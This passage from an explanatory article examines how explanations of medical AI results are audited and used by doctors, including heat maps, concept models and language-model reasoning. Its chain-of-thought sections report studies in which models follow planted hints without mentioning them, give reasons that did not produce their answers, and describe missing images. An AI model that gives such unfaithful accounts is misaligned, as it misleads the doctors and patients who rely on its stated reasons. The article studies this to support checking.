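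DeGrave thought hospitals had probably not used such models widely for diagnosis. Several hospitals had installed one of them, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

### Auditing a model and justifying one diagnosis

Janizek told the Allen School that a model might seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that the problems became clear only over many. Suppose one map in ten highlights a side marker. Someone who looks at five maps has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of seeing no such map. An auditor who looks at 200 will see about 20 and can ask what they have in common.

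The auditor also doesn't need every map to be faithful, because a few bad ones among 200 will not hide a strong pattern. That pattern is only a suspicion until the auditor has edited the images or tested the model at another hospital. A doctor who uses one map to justify a diagnosis needs that map to be faithful, and she usually has no time to check it. The original evidence for Grad-CAM was also about models rather than patients. It showed that the maps helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one.

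Auditing has limits too. If a method always highlights outlines, looking at more maps will not correct the mistake. Maps also cannot reveal a shortcut in the same place as the disease, such as the brightness a particular scanner gives to the lungs.

If the map for the woman's polyp is brightest over the forceps, the software may be using them as a shortcut, since doctors probably bring out forceps more often when they suspect cancer. Her doctor then has a reason to examine the polyp again and report the picture to whoever monitors the software. If the map is brightest over the polyp, the doctor can say that the software marked that spot, but the doctor's reasons for taking a tissue sample should come from what she sees there.

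### Similar past cases

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies and classed 37 as tests of methods that assign importance to inputs or areas, such as heat maps. Only 11 tested explanations by example, and 6 tested explanations by medical concept. The evidence for these alternatives is limited because 33 of the 51 studies involved ten or fewer clinicians, and the reviewers rated about 60% as having a high risk of bias.

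To explain a result by example, software can compare the numbers in one of the network's late layers with those for past pictures and show the closest matches with their diagnoses. The doctor could tell the woman that eight of the ten pictures the software matched most closely to hers showed cancer. She can look at the matches and judge whether they resemble the polyp in any way that matters.

But the network's measure of similarity may have matched pictures because they came from the same camera. Finding eight cancers among ten matches also doesn't mean the risk is 80%. If half of the pictures in the archive show cancer but only a few per cent of polyps in the clinic are cancerous, the matches will make cancer seem far more likely than it is.

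Another design, ProtoPNet, learns typical parts of images in training and calculates its score from how closely parts of a new image resemble them. The comparison is therefore part of the model's calculation, but the doctor still has to judge what the matching parts have in common.

In one study in the review, explanations by example raised clinicians' accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another, which used ProtoPNet, explanations helped clinicians when the model was right but made them less accurate when it was wrong. The explanations increased clinicians' confidence in both cases.

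### Named medical concepts

A concept bottleneck model first scores features that doctors have names for, then calculates its result from those scores alone. An invented version for polyps might use two, each scored from 0 to 1:

log-odds of cancer = −3 + 2.5 × irregular border + 2 × sunken centre

If the software scores the woman's polyp 0.9 for an irregular border and 0.8 for a sunken centre, the log-odds of cancer are 0.85, or a 70% chance. Her doctor can say that these two features produced the estimate and show her both on the screen. If the doctor sees that the border is smooth, she can change its score to 0, which lowers the estimate to 20%, but she could not make such a correction with a heat map.

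This works only if experts have labelled the concepts in thousands of training pictures and the important signs have names. The first stage is still an opaque network, so it could score a border as irregular because of forceps in the picture. The doctor can catch such a mistake only if she can see the feature herself.

A method called TCAV tests an existing network for concepts such as irregular borders. Developers collect pictures with and without irregular borders, find the direction in the network's internal numbers that separates the two sets, and measure whether a shift in that direction raises the cancer score. TCAV usually describes how the model responds to many pictures, so it is more useful for an audit than for explaining one patient's result.

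Ud Din and colleagues describe a test of concept-based explanations for pregnancy ultrasound involving six hospitals and 46 clinicians. The outlines of relevant structures in these explanations were useful in 72.4% of cases. In other studies, clinicians considered concept-based explanations more clinically relevant than heat maps. These findings are mostly opinions about usefulness and do not show that the concept scores were correct.

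### Counterfactual images

To make a counterfactual image, software alters the patient's picture just enough to change the model's result. DeGrave and colleagues' altered X-rays are examples. For the woman's polyp, the software might smooth the border until the score falls below the threshold. Her doctor could then tell her that the model would not have flagged the polyp if it had looked like the altered picture. Unlike a heat map, comparing the two pictures shows what changed as well as where.

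The network that alters the image may change several things at once. If it smooths the border and also removes the forceps, the doctor cannot tell which change mattered until someone tests each one separately. The altered image is also easy to misunderstand. It shows what would have changed the model's result, but not how the polyp would look after treatment or whether the polyp is harmless.

Ud Din and colleagues describe a study that randomly assigned 118 people to counterfactual images or to one of two methods, including LIME, that highlight areas of an image. Counterfactual images did best for understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants were not medical experts, so the result may apply more to patients than to doctors. Greater trust also does not show that an explanation is faithful, so a hospital would still have to check that the altered images reflect what the model uses.

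## Reading the reasons a language model gives

A language model can give reasons in prose, which seems to avoid the difficulties of feature lists and heat maps. If a doctor asks why it suggested bowel cancer, the response reads like a consultant's letter, with findings, mechanisms and alternatives. She can also ask it to write out steps before its answer, a technique called chain-of-thought, and newer "reasoning models" do this by default.

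Many researchers assume that the reasoning steps a language model writes show how it reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought. Of the 35 about medical AI, 14 relied on the steps in this way.

The reasoning steps that a language model writes are part of its output, just like the answer. Reasons written after an answer cannot have produced it. Steps written before the answer can influence it, because the model predicts each new fragment from all the text so far. The model may need these steps on hard problems. Even then, the network's internal calculation can reach the answer without following the written steps.

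Barez and colleagues describe a study that traced what happened inside the model Claude 3.5 Haiku when it added 36 and 59. The model partly used something like a lookup table for sums of about that size. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That is probably the most common explanation of addition in its training text.

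### Correct reasons that did not produce the answer

By reading the reasons a language model gives, a doctor can judge whether they are medically correct and whether they support the answer, but not whether they accurately describe how the model reached it.

Suppose the 62-year-old woman's doctor pastes her record into a language model and asks for the most likely diagnosis. The record shows low haemoglobin and weight loss, and ends with the note "?bowel cancer", which the doctor typed last week. The model answers that bowel cancer is most likely. It explains that a bowel tumour can bleed slowly, which lowers haemoglobin, and that weight loss is another recognised sign of the disease. Both statements are correct and support the answer.

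The doctor then deletes her note and asks again, several times. Now the model answers coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten that damages the intestine, and points out that this can also cause anaemia and weight loss. So the note had tipped the first answer towards cancer, but the reasons did not mention it. They were unfaithful because they left out something that mattered. (Barez and colleagues do not require a faithful account to list every internal calculation, only the important causes.)

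The low haemoglobin and weight loss are still good clinical reasons for a colonoscopy. But counting the model's answer as a second opinion would be a mistake, because it largely repeated the doctor's own suspicion.

### Testing with a planted hint

Researchers test faithfulness in much the same way:

1. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with an added cue that has no medical value, such as a line stating that a particular wrong option is correct.
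3. They pick out the questions where the answer changed to that option. The cue probably caused the change, although some answers vary from run to run anyway.
4. They count how often the stated reasons mention the cue.

The best-known early test is by Turpin and colleagues (2023). According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B, but their explanations never mentioned the order. When the bias led to a wrong answer, the models still produced detailed arguments for that answer. Biased prompts lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of tasks.

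Reasoning models did somewhat better, but still not well. In a 2025 Anthropic study, which Barez and colleagues also summarise, researchers added an answer to the prompt as a hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran the test on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They used ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded. When a hint named a wrong option, the models chose it in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in 51% of these cases, but Claude still followed the wrong hint 80% of the time. The other two models' explanations almost never mentioned it.

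A line that announces the answer is an unusually strong cue, and developers train these models to follow instructions. A subtler cue that Afolabi and colleagues tried, the position of the right option in earlier examples, had hardly any effect. So the results do not show that any stray detail will change a diagnosis. But a referral letter that names a suspected disease is also a strong cue, and doctors paste such letters into language models.

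Reasoning models often produce a long "thinking" text and then a shorter answer with reasons. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 freely available models. In 55.4% of them, only the thinking text mentioned the hint, and in 11.8% neither text did. Commercial products may hide the thinking text or show a summary of it, so doctors who use them could miss most of these mentions.

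*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's steps can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might make a model rely more on a patient's weight loss in reaching its answer. An explanation that cites only the weight loss would then be incomplete but not invented. This is a fair criticism of treating the hint test as a complete measure of faithfulness, but it does not help a doctor much, because she still would not learn that the referral letter had influenced the answer.

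### Testing by removing a stated reason

Researchers can also test a stated reason by removing it, much as they test a heat map by covering part of a scan. Afolabi and colleagues had each model support its steps with quotations from the question, then blanked out the quoted passages one at a time. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer.

Taking that figure to mean that 90% of the reasons had no influence on the answer would overstate the problem. A patient with four signs of pneumonia still seems to have it when one sign is missing, so a doctor would not change her mind either. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing single steps gives only a lower limit on how much the steps matter.

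*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) grouped by type the medical concepts that models cited as reasons for their answers. Only 19.2% of the cited symptoms had driven the answer, compared with 31.8% of the anatomical findings. One case concerned DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic condition that can affect the heart, the face and the glands that control calcium. The heart defects and underactive glands had driven the model's answer, but the unusual facial features it also cited had not. All three are recognised signs of the syndrome, so a doctor could not have guessed which ones had driven the answer.

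Researchers can run a similar test on software that decides whether a patient can join a clinical trial. If the software gives her kidney function as the reason for rejecting her, they can change her record to show normal kidney function and check whether it now accepts her. In *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), removing the stated reason for rejection often did not change a language model's decision.

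### Descriptions of images

Language models that accept images can misdescribe a medical image and still give the right diagnosis. In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave an early model of this kind 207 picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It got 81.6% right, while physicians without reference books got 77.8%. Physicians then checked the model's reasons and found flaws in 35.5% of the cases it had answered correctly. Most of the flaws were in its description of the image, which was wrong in 27.2% of the correctly answered cases. In one case, it correctly diagnosed a severe form of syphilis but did not recognise that two skin lesions, shown from different angles, came from the same disease.

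More recent models can describe images they were never given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 about images without supplying any. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing medical images, it named diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer), more often than it reported a normal result or no diagnosis. If an image fails to upload, a model could therefore still produce a detailed and alarming report.

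Four models also kept 70–80% of their accuracy on standard image tests after the researchers removed the images, because they could work out many answers from the wording of the questions. Their explanations still described what the missing images supposedly showed. A good score on such tests is therefore weak evidence that a model has used the image. These figures are not comparable with those from 2024, because Jin and colleagues always supplied the image.

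### Answers with sources

Some medical products search a collection of guidelines or papers, insert the most relevant passages into the prompt, and instruct the model to answer from them with citations. This method, called retrieval, gives the model more recent and specific information than it may have learned in training, and it lets the doctor read the cited sources.

A citation does not guarantee that the source supports the sentence. *MedCite* (2025) measures citation recall, which is high if a statement's sources together support all of it, and citation precision, which is high if the individual citations are relevant. Both can be low even in a product that puts a reference after every sentence. In SourceCheckup, a 2025 study of the web sources that language models cite for medical questions, half or more of the responses were not fully supported by their sources.

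Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) summarise that study in *Verifiable by Construction* and set a stricter task. They gave 14 models sections of four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes, and asked 222 invented questions that the guidelines could answer. The models had to support every claim with a word-for-word quotation. The table shows the results for six of the models as shares of each model's claims.

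| Model | Has a genuine quotation | Quotation supports the whole claim | Full support in the quotation or elsewhere in the sections supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 78% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 76% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 74% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 37% | 85% |
| Kimi K3 | 98% | 33% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36% | 13% | 29% |

Most of the larger models rarely invented quotations, but they often quoted too little. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation supported the aspirin and the dose but did not mention the 12th week. In other claims, models changed "should" to "must" or extended advice for people with diabetes to everyone. The last column suggests that a doctor who reads the rest of the quoted section will usually find the missing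 support.

A language model judged the support, and it agreed closely with two of the researchers on 70 sampled cases. The task was easier than ordinary use because the answer was always in the guidelines. A supported claim can still be wrong, since a guideline can be out of date.

Sources are useful even though they don't show how the model reached its answer. If the guideline recommends a colonoscopy for patients like the 62-year-old woman, that is a clinical reason, and it is as good as if the doctor had found the page herself. The doctor does have to consider what the search left out, because a model can quote one guideline accurately and miss another that contradicts it. Wallace found that the way a doctor phrases a question can also change the conclusion a model draws from good documents.

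### Whether the text invites too much deference

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that people should stop asking models for reasons. Text such as "first I considered this, then I revised it" resembles a person thinking, so readers easily treat the software as capable of judgment. If they also believe that AI is superior to human experts, the apparent reasoning may persuade them to accept the software's conclusion instead of weighing the evidence themselves.

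The paper's evidence comes largely from kinds of explanation other than step-by-step text. It has no new data, and it does not claim that step-by-step text always increases deference. In one study it cites, some participants who saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts concluded that "the model must know something I don't". In another, on skin disease, lay people with explanations were more prone to automation bias, while experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better.

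Barez and colleagues note that some researchers find the text useful whether or not it is faithful. A model might reach a correct diagnosis by copying the answer from similar cases in its training data, then explain it with textbook medicine. The explanation would be unfaithful, but a doctor could still use it to understand and verify the diagnosis. Barez and colleagues add that relying on such explanations could lead to too much trust and hide systematic errors.

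The reply is convincing for statements the doctor can and does check. It does not cover a sentence such as "the overall picture strongly suggests cancer", which gives her nothing to look up. It also depends on her having time to check. A doctor who skims six plausible paragraphs between appointments is in the position that worries Lack and colleagues.

A language model can give a selection of true facts that support a wrong diagnosis, so checking each statement is not quite enough. It is better to ask the model for the findings for and against each likely diagnosis, with a source for each medical claim, than to ask how it reached its answer.

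### A checking routine

For the woman with low haemoglobin and weight loss, her doctor could check the model's answer in four steps:

1. Compare every fact about the patient with her record. If the text mentions low ferritin and nobody has measured it, the doctor should discard that reason and order the test.
2. Open the sources that matter to the decision. The passage has to support the whole claim, apply to a 62-year-old woman and come from a current guideline.
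3. Look for a finding that would count against the answer. Slow bleeding usually lowers ferritin, so a normal result would make it a less likely cause of her anaemia, although inflammation can raise ferritin and hide a lack of iron.
4. Ask again in a new conversation, with the suggestive details removed and the medical findings left in.

In the third step, the doctor can also ask the model which realistic test result would make another diagnosis more likely. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that a model may be good at citing facts that support its answer but poor at identifying what would change it. The doctor should therefore also rely on her own knowledge.

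The details to remove in the fourth step include the doctor's note, a diagnosis suggested in a referral letter and the patient's theory about her illness. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models could end up arguing for a user's false belief. The doctor should also remove the 20% score, because a language model adds no new evidence by repeating it.

The doctor should ask each version several times, since answers can vary even when the prompt is the same. If cancer comes first only when her note is included, she should give the model's ranking no weight. The woman's haemoglobin and weight loss still justify the colonoscopy, and the doctor can add a blood test for coeliac disease. If the answer stays the same without the note, she can rule out the note as its cause, but the diagnosis could still be wrong.

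When the question is about an image, the doctor can ask it again without attaching the image. If the model still describes a polyp with an irregular border, she should disregard its earlier description and rely on what she or a specialist can see in the image.

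## Deciding whether to follow the result

A doctor who has read the software's reasons still has to decide whether to act on its result. She can accept wrong advice because of automation bias, or reject correct advice, which is called under-reliance. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, refers to under-reliance as algorithmic aversion.

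An explanation helps doctors decide whether to follow a result only if it makes them better at telling right advice from wrong. Researchers can test this in experiments, because they know which advice is wrong.

### How strongly wrong advice affects doctors

In an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues measured automation bias in mammography. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, with a suggested rating beside each one. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. They made the first 10 suggestions correct so that the product would seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

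| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These figures do not apply directly to hospitals, because the product was not real and the researchers chose how often it was wrong.

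Very experienced readers resisted the AI's false alarms better than inexperienced readers did in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers checked 20 scans for aneurysms (bulges in the arteries of the brain), with and without AI. Of the scans on which the AI had raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without its help but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

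### Heat maps and marked areas

Regulators have hoped that explanations would let clinicians notice bad advice. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*) in 13 American states (AHRQ PSNet, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, 2024). The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. A model also rated each possibility. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, were also shown a heat map of the chest X-ray.

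Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. Every clinician also saw three cases with a deliberately biased model, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and heat maps did not help the clinicians recover the lost accuracy.

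The heat maps for the age-biased model highlighted features outside the lungs, such as low bone density. They therefore showed evidence of the fault, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. To use that evidence, clinicians had to realise that highlighted bones meant the model was responding to the patient's age.

Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each assessed 25 brain scans three times. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes that the explanations prompted were wrong. In a larger experiment, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heat maps did not make them rely less on the AI's wrong suggestions, even with numerical details added. Another team tracked physicians'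 eye movements and found that the physicians looked at the explanations no more when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

Marking the relevant area of an X-ray can still be useful when the advice is correct. In 2022, researchers showed 220 American physicians eight chest X-rays each, with advice that supposedly came from an AI tool as good as an expert. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. Some physicians saw a box around the relevant area, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition for comparison.

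| Advice | Correct diagnoses with a box | Correct diagnoses with a typical X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The difference in the second row was not significant, though the experiment may have included too little wrong advice to detect a difference. Physicians who saw boxes also agreed with the advice more quickly, whether or not it was right. The researchers interpret this as the physicians relying on the advice without verifying it.

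A doctor's overall accuracy depends on how often the advice is right:

overall accuracy = share of right advice × accuracy with right advice + share of wrong advice × accuracy with wrong advice

Average accuracy with boxes is 0.75 × 92.8% + 0.25 × 23.6%, or about 75%, compared with about 70% for typical X-rays. The average was higher with boxes even though physicians who saw them were no better at catching errors. Anything that makes doctors agree more often with a tool that is usually right will raise their average accuracy. To find out whether an explanation helps doctors catch mistakes, a hospital has to look separately at the cases where the tool was wrong.

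### Reasons in words and lists

The most favourable result for explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 101 American radiologists each typed in diagnoses for 20 cases, based on a short description and at least one CT or MRI image per case. One group had no support, and the others saw the output of GPT-4, since superseded, in one of three formats.

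| Format | Model's diagnosis was right | Radiologists' gain over no support | Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses in order of likelihood | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasons | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

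Spitzer and colleagues think the steps helped radiologists judge when the model was wrong, but the results support this only in comparison with the list of five. Radiologists who saw the steps followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The model was also right more often in the step-by-step format, so part of the gain came from better advice. It was wrong in only four of the 20 cases in that format, a small sample for judging how well radiologists catch errors.

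The researchers also looked only at cases where the model's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in all three formats, and found no significant advantage for the steps. Radiologists were right in 94% of these cases with the steps, 96% with the list and 90% with the plain diagnosis. This comparison leaves out cases where the support may have made the most difference. A separate analysis, which adjusted for whether the model was right, still favoured the steps. The experiment therefore gives some reason to prefer the steps to a ranked list, but it is only weak evidence that reading them helps a doctor reject a wrong diagnosis.

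Treatment decisions may give doctors more to check. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked eight clinicians to choose insulin doses for 40 cases. The clinicians first worked alone, then saw the software's dose, and finally saw the dose with a list of reasons, such as earlier glucose readings and doses. Their average error, measured against doses chosen by three specialists, fell from 1.14 units to 1.01, then 0.89.

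The clinicians did significantly better with both the dose and the reasons than when working alone. No other difference was significant, so the reasons may have added nothing. The improvement was significant for the four junior clinicians but not for the four senior ones. All eight saw the same cases each time, at least a week apart, so practice could explain some of the gain.

In 10 cases, the researchers shuffled the reasons so that they no longer made medical sense, without telling the clinicians. They scored the benefit of the explanations by combining accuracy with confidence. The faulty reasons weakened the benefit and sometimes reversed it, especially for junior clinicians, who had gained the most from good reasons.

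How often software is right may matter more than how it presents its reasons. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 22 general practitioners each diagnosed 40 cases of lung disease with a conversational AI. The researchers varied how often the AI was wrong and whether it presented its reasons as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The doctors were significantly more accurate with the more reliable version (97.5%) than with the less reliable one (95.5%), but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy.

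The doctors did trust some formats more than others, rating highlighted text 4.2 out of 5 on average and tables 3.0, and they worked most slowly with flowcharts. They chose each diagnosis from three options and were nearly always right, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on accuracy. It also didn't test how doctors did without explanations.

### When doctors reject right advice

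In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists gave a different diagnosis in 6% to 25% of the cases where GPT-4 was right, depending on the format and quality of the explanation. The model alone did better than every group of radiologists, so those who could see its answers would have scored higher on these cases by always copying them.

Under-reliance is harder to recognise in a working hospital. Ud Din and colleagues describe an emergency department that gave 45 physicians an accurate model for COVID-19 X-rays, with heat maps. The physicians did not change their diagnoses. They may have ignored useful advice, or they may have learned nothing new from the model. By contrast, explainable software for grading narrowed neck arteries significantly improved diagnosis at three centres.

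A doctor's past experience with a tool can also make her reject good advice. Chu and colleagues cite research in which people's trust in automated systems fell quickly after an error and was hard to restore. A doctor who saw a wrong sepsis alert yesterday may dismiss today's without examining the patient, even if the tool is right often enough to be worth using.

### Why the experiments disagree

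The most useful explanations seem to give the doctor something to check. A radiologist can look inside a box on an X-ray, and a diabetes doctor can compare a listed glucose reading with the chart. A heat map on a brain scan may only show a neurosurgeon the tumour she was already looking at. This probably explains part of the pattern, but few experiments have compared different kinds of explanation on the same task.

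Checking also takes knowledge and time. Less experienced doctors have more to learn from a good explanation but are less likely to recognise a bad one. The general practitioners in Chu and colleagues' experiment took longer per case with the less reliable AI (about 102 seconds) than with the more reliable one (88 seconds), perhaps because they were checking the less reliable AI's advice. A doctor between appointments may not have time to do this. More detail can also be unhelpful. In a breast cancer study of 28 clinicians described by Ud Din and colleagues, adding more explanation made the software harder to understand and lowered diagnostic accuracy.

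Studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Of the 33 studies in the review that measured trust, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six explicitly tested safety, for example by including wrong advice, and two of those found an improvement. In one of the other four, ten clinicians followed the AI's advice 86% of the time even when it had been made wrong on purpose. Doctors' opinions are a poor substitute for such tests. The 220 physicians who saw boxes or typical X-rays rated the two kinds of advice about equally useful, although the physicians were more accurate with one than with the other.

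### A procedure for agreeing or overriding

A doctor should record her own view before she looks at the software's reasons, so that she can tell later whether the software changed her mind. Researchers have the same difficulty. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* counts an answer as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion, but a doctor might have made the same mistake without it. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* used a more informative design. Doctors first said whether they saw air around a collapsed lung, then saw the AI's marking and said whether it had changed their decision to order a CT scan.

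The evidence that this step prevents mistakes is weak. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnosis if doctors saw them before forming a first idea, but hardly helped if they saw them afterwards. The 220 physicians looked at each X-ray before they saw the advice, yet when the advice was wrong, only about a quarter of their diagnoses were right. None of these experiments compared doctors who wrote down their view with doctors who did not. The note is therefore mainly a record, and the doctor should skip it in an emergency. When she does write one, she must still be willing to change her mind.

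She should then compare her view with the result, taking into account how often each is right. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question the tool is right for 90 of 100 patients and the doctor for 80, and that their mistakes are unrelated:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 72 | 18 |
| Tool wrong | 8 | 2 |

The doctor and the tool disagree about 26 patients, and the tool is right about 18 of them. In these cases, a doctor who always overrode the tool would make 18 mistakes, while one who always followed it would make 8. The point of examining the reasons is to find those 8. When the doctor and the tool agree, they are right about 72 of 74 patients, but agreement is less reassuring if both relied on the same misleading record.

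If the doctor and the software disagree, the doctor should find out where. They may be using different facts, reading the same fact differently or applying different thresholds for action. One of the two safety successes in the review supports this step. Its ten clinicians were more accurate when they saw evidence for and against a diagnosis than when they saw a single prediction. The software in the other study also prompted comparison, by showing doctors similar past cases. Both studies were small, but they suggest that doctors do better when the software gives them alternatives to weigh.

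The doctor should also check for information that the model did not have, because a model cannot allow for a fact it never received. The experiments offer little evidence on this check. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, for instance, the model and the radiologists worked from the same case material, so nobody could question the patient. The check is easy to misuse, because a doctor who dislikes a result can nearly always find a fact the model lacked. The missing fact should be one that she can verify and that would clearly change the risk.

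If checking settles a doctor's disagreement with the result, she can act on the better-supported view. If it doesn't, she can order another test or ask a colleague, and take the safer course in the meantime. Ud Din and colleagues found hardly any research on how explanations affect patients' health, so this advice rests on medical reasoning.

Finally, she should note why she followed or overrode the result. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they had changed their assessments of mammograms after seeing AI output. Some changed a rating because the AI had highlighted something they had missed, and others because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason they gave. A colleague can check the doctor's reason if it is a specific overlooked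 finding, but not if the note records only that the AI disagreed. The study does not show that writing notes improves decisions, though a hospital could use them to count how often overriding the tool was right.

### The patient whose anaemia had another cause

The software has already flagged the 62-year-old woman, so her doctor cannot form a view without knowing about the flag. The doctor can still talk to her before opening the list of factors behind the 20%. The patient mentions that she had a hip replacement at another hospital five weeks ago and lost a lot of blood. The model used a blood count taken two weeks after the operation.

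1. The doctor writes down her own view. The operation probably explains the low haemoglobin, but not the weight loss, which began months earlier. She would repeat the blood count and order a stool test for hidden blood.
2. She compares this with the result. The software puts the risk at 20% and suggests a colonoscopy, while she thinks the risk is lower.
3. She opens the list of factors and sees low haemoglobin at the top. She and the software agree on the value but differ on what it means.
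4. She checks what the model lacked. It does not use operations, and the hospital's record does not mention this one. She asks the other hospital for its blood results, which show a normal haemoglobin the day before surgery and a low one the day after.
5. She decides not to act on the 20%. With the haemoglobin from before the operation, the model gives about 4%. Because the weight loss is still unexplained, she orders the stool test now and another blood count in six weeks. She will offer a colonoscopy if the stool test finds blood, the haemoglobin does not recover or the weight loss continues.
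6. She records the operation, both haemoglobin values, the two estimates and the results that would make her change the plan.

The fourth step could have shown that the doctor was wrong. If the haemoglobin had already been low before surgery, the operation would not have explained it, and she would have had no good reason to disregard the 20%. The 4% is only an estimate, and it does not rule out cancer.

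She also reports the case to the team that monitors the software. Other patients who have had operations elsewhere may have high scores for the same reason, and their doctors may not have thought to ask.

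## Explaining the result to the patient

After deciding what to do about a result, a doctor has to explain it to a patient who may never have heard of the software. The explanation should depend on what patients want to know and are likely to understand.

### What patients want to know

Surveys suggest that AI can make patients trust a doctor's advice less. For *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,185 American adults in the summer of 2024. Each respondent read six scenarios, including the offer of a colonoscopy to someone at high risk of colon cancer. The doctor made the recommendation alone in two scenarios, used a risk calculator in two and used AI in two. The odds that respondents trusted the recommendation, rather than distrusted it, were 0.59 times as high with AI as with a calculator.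 If 80 of 100 people trusted a recommendation made with a calculator, about 70 would trust one made with AI.

The survey's wording probably explains part of this gap. Respondents were told that risk calculators use simple maths and can easily explain their predictions, but that AI "cannot always explain the rules it used". The definitions did not mention accuracy. AI had a smaller effect on what people said they would do. The odds that they said they were likely, rather than unlikely, to follow the advice were 0.84 times as high with AI as with a calculator.

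In every scenario except depression, the largest group of respondents preferred a doctor with a risk calculator, and no more than about a fifth preferred a doctor with AI in any scenario. A doctor who responded to this preference by calling every risk score a calculator would mislead patients when the score came from several hundred decision trees, because they would probably imagine a sum that someone could show them.

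People seem to care less about explanations when they know that an unexplained system is more accurate. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, studied two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry, totalling 36 jurors. After five days of hearing experts and discussing the evidence, the jurors chose between a system that gave full explanations but was less accurate than human experts, one that was as accurate as human experts and gave partial explanations, and one that was more accurate than human experts but gave no explanations. For diagnosing strokes, 31 of the 36 chose the most accurate system. For matching donated kidneys to patients, 33 did, and one group of jurors compared a match to winning the lottery, where you don't need to know "which order the balls come up". Only 8 chose the most accurate system for a criminal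 justice decision.

The organisers set the accuracy levels to make the choice clear, so the votes do not show that real hospitals face it. The jurors were also advising the health service, not hearing about their own scans. Even so, 13 of them thought it was at least fairly important to explain a kidney decision to the patient.

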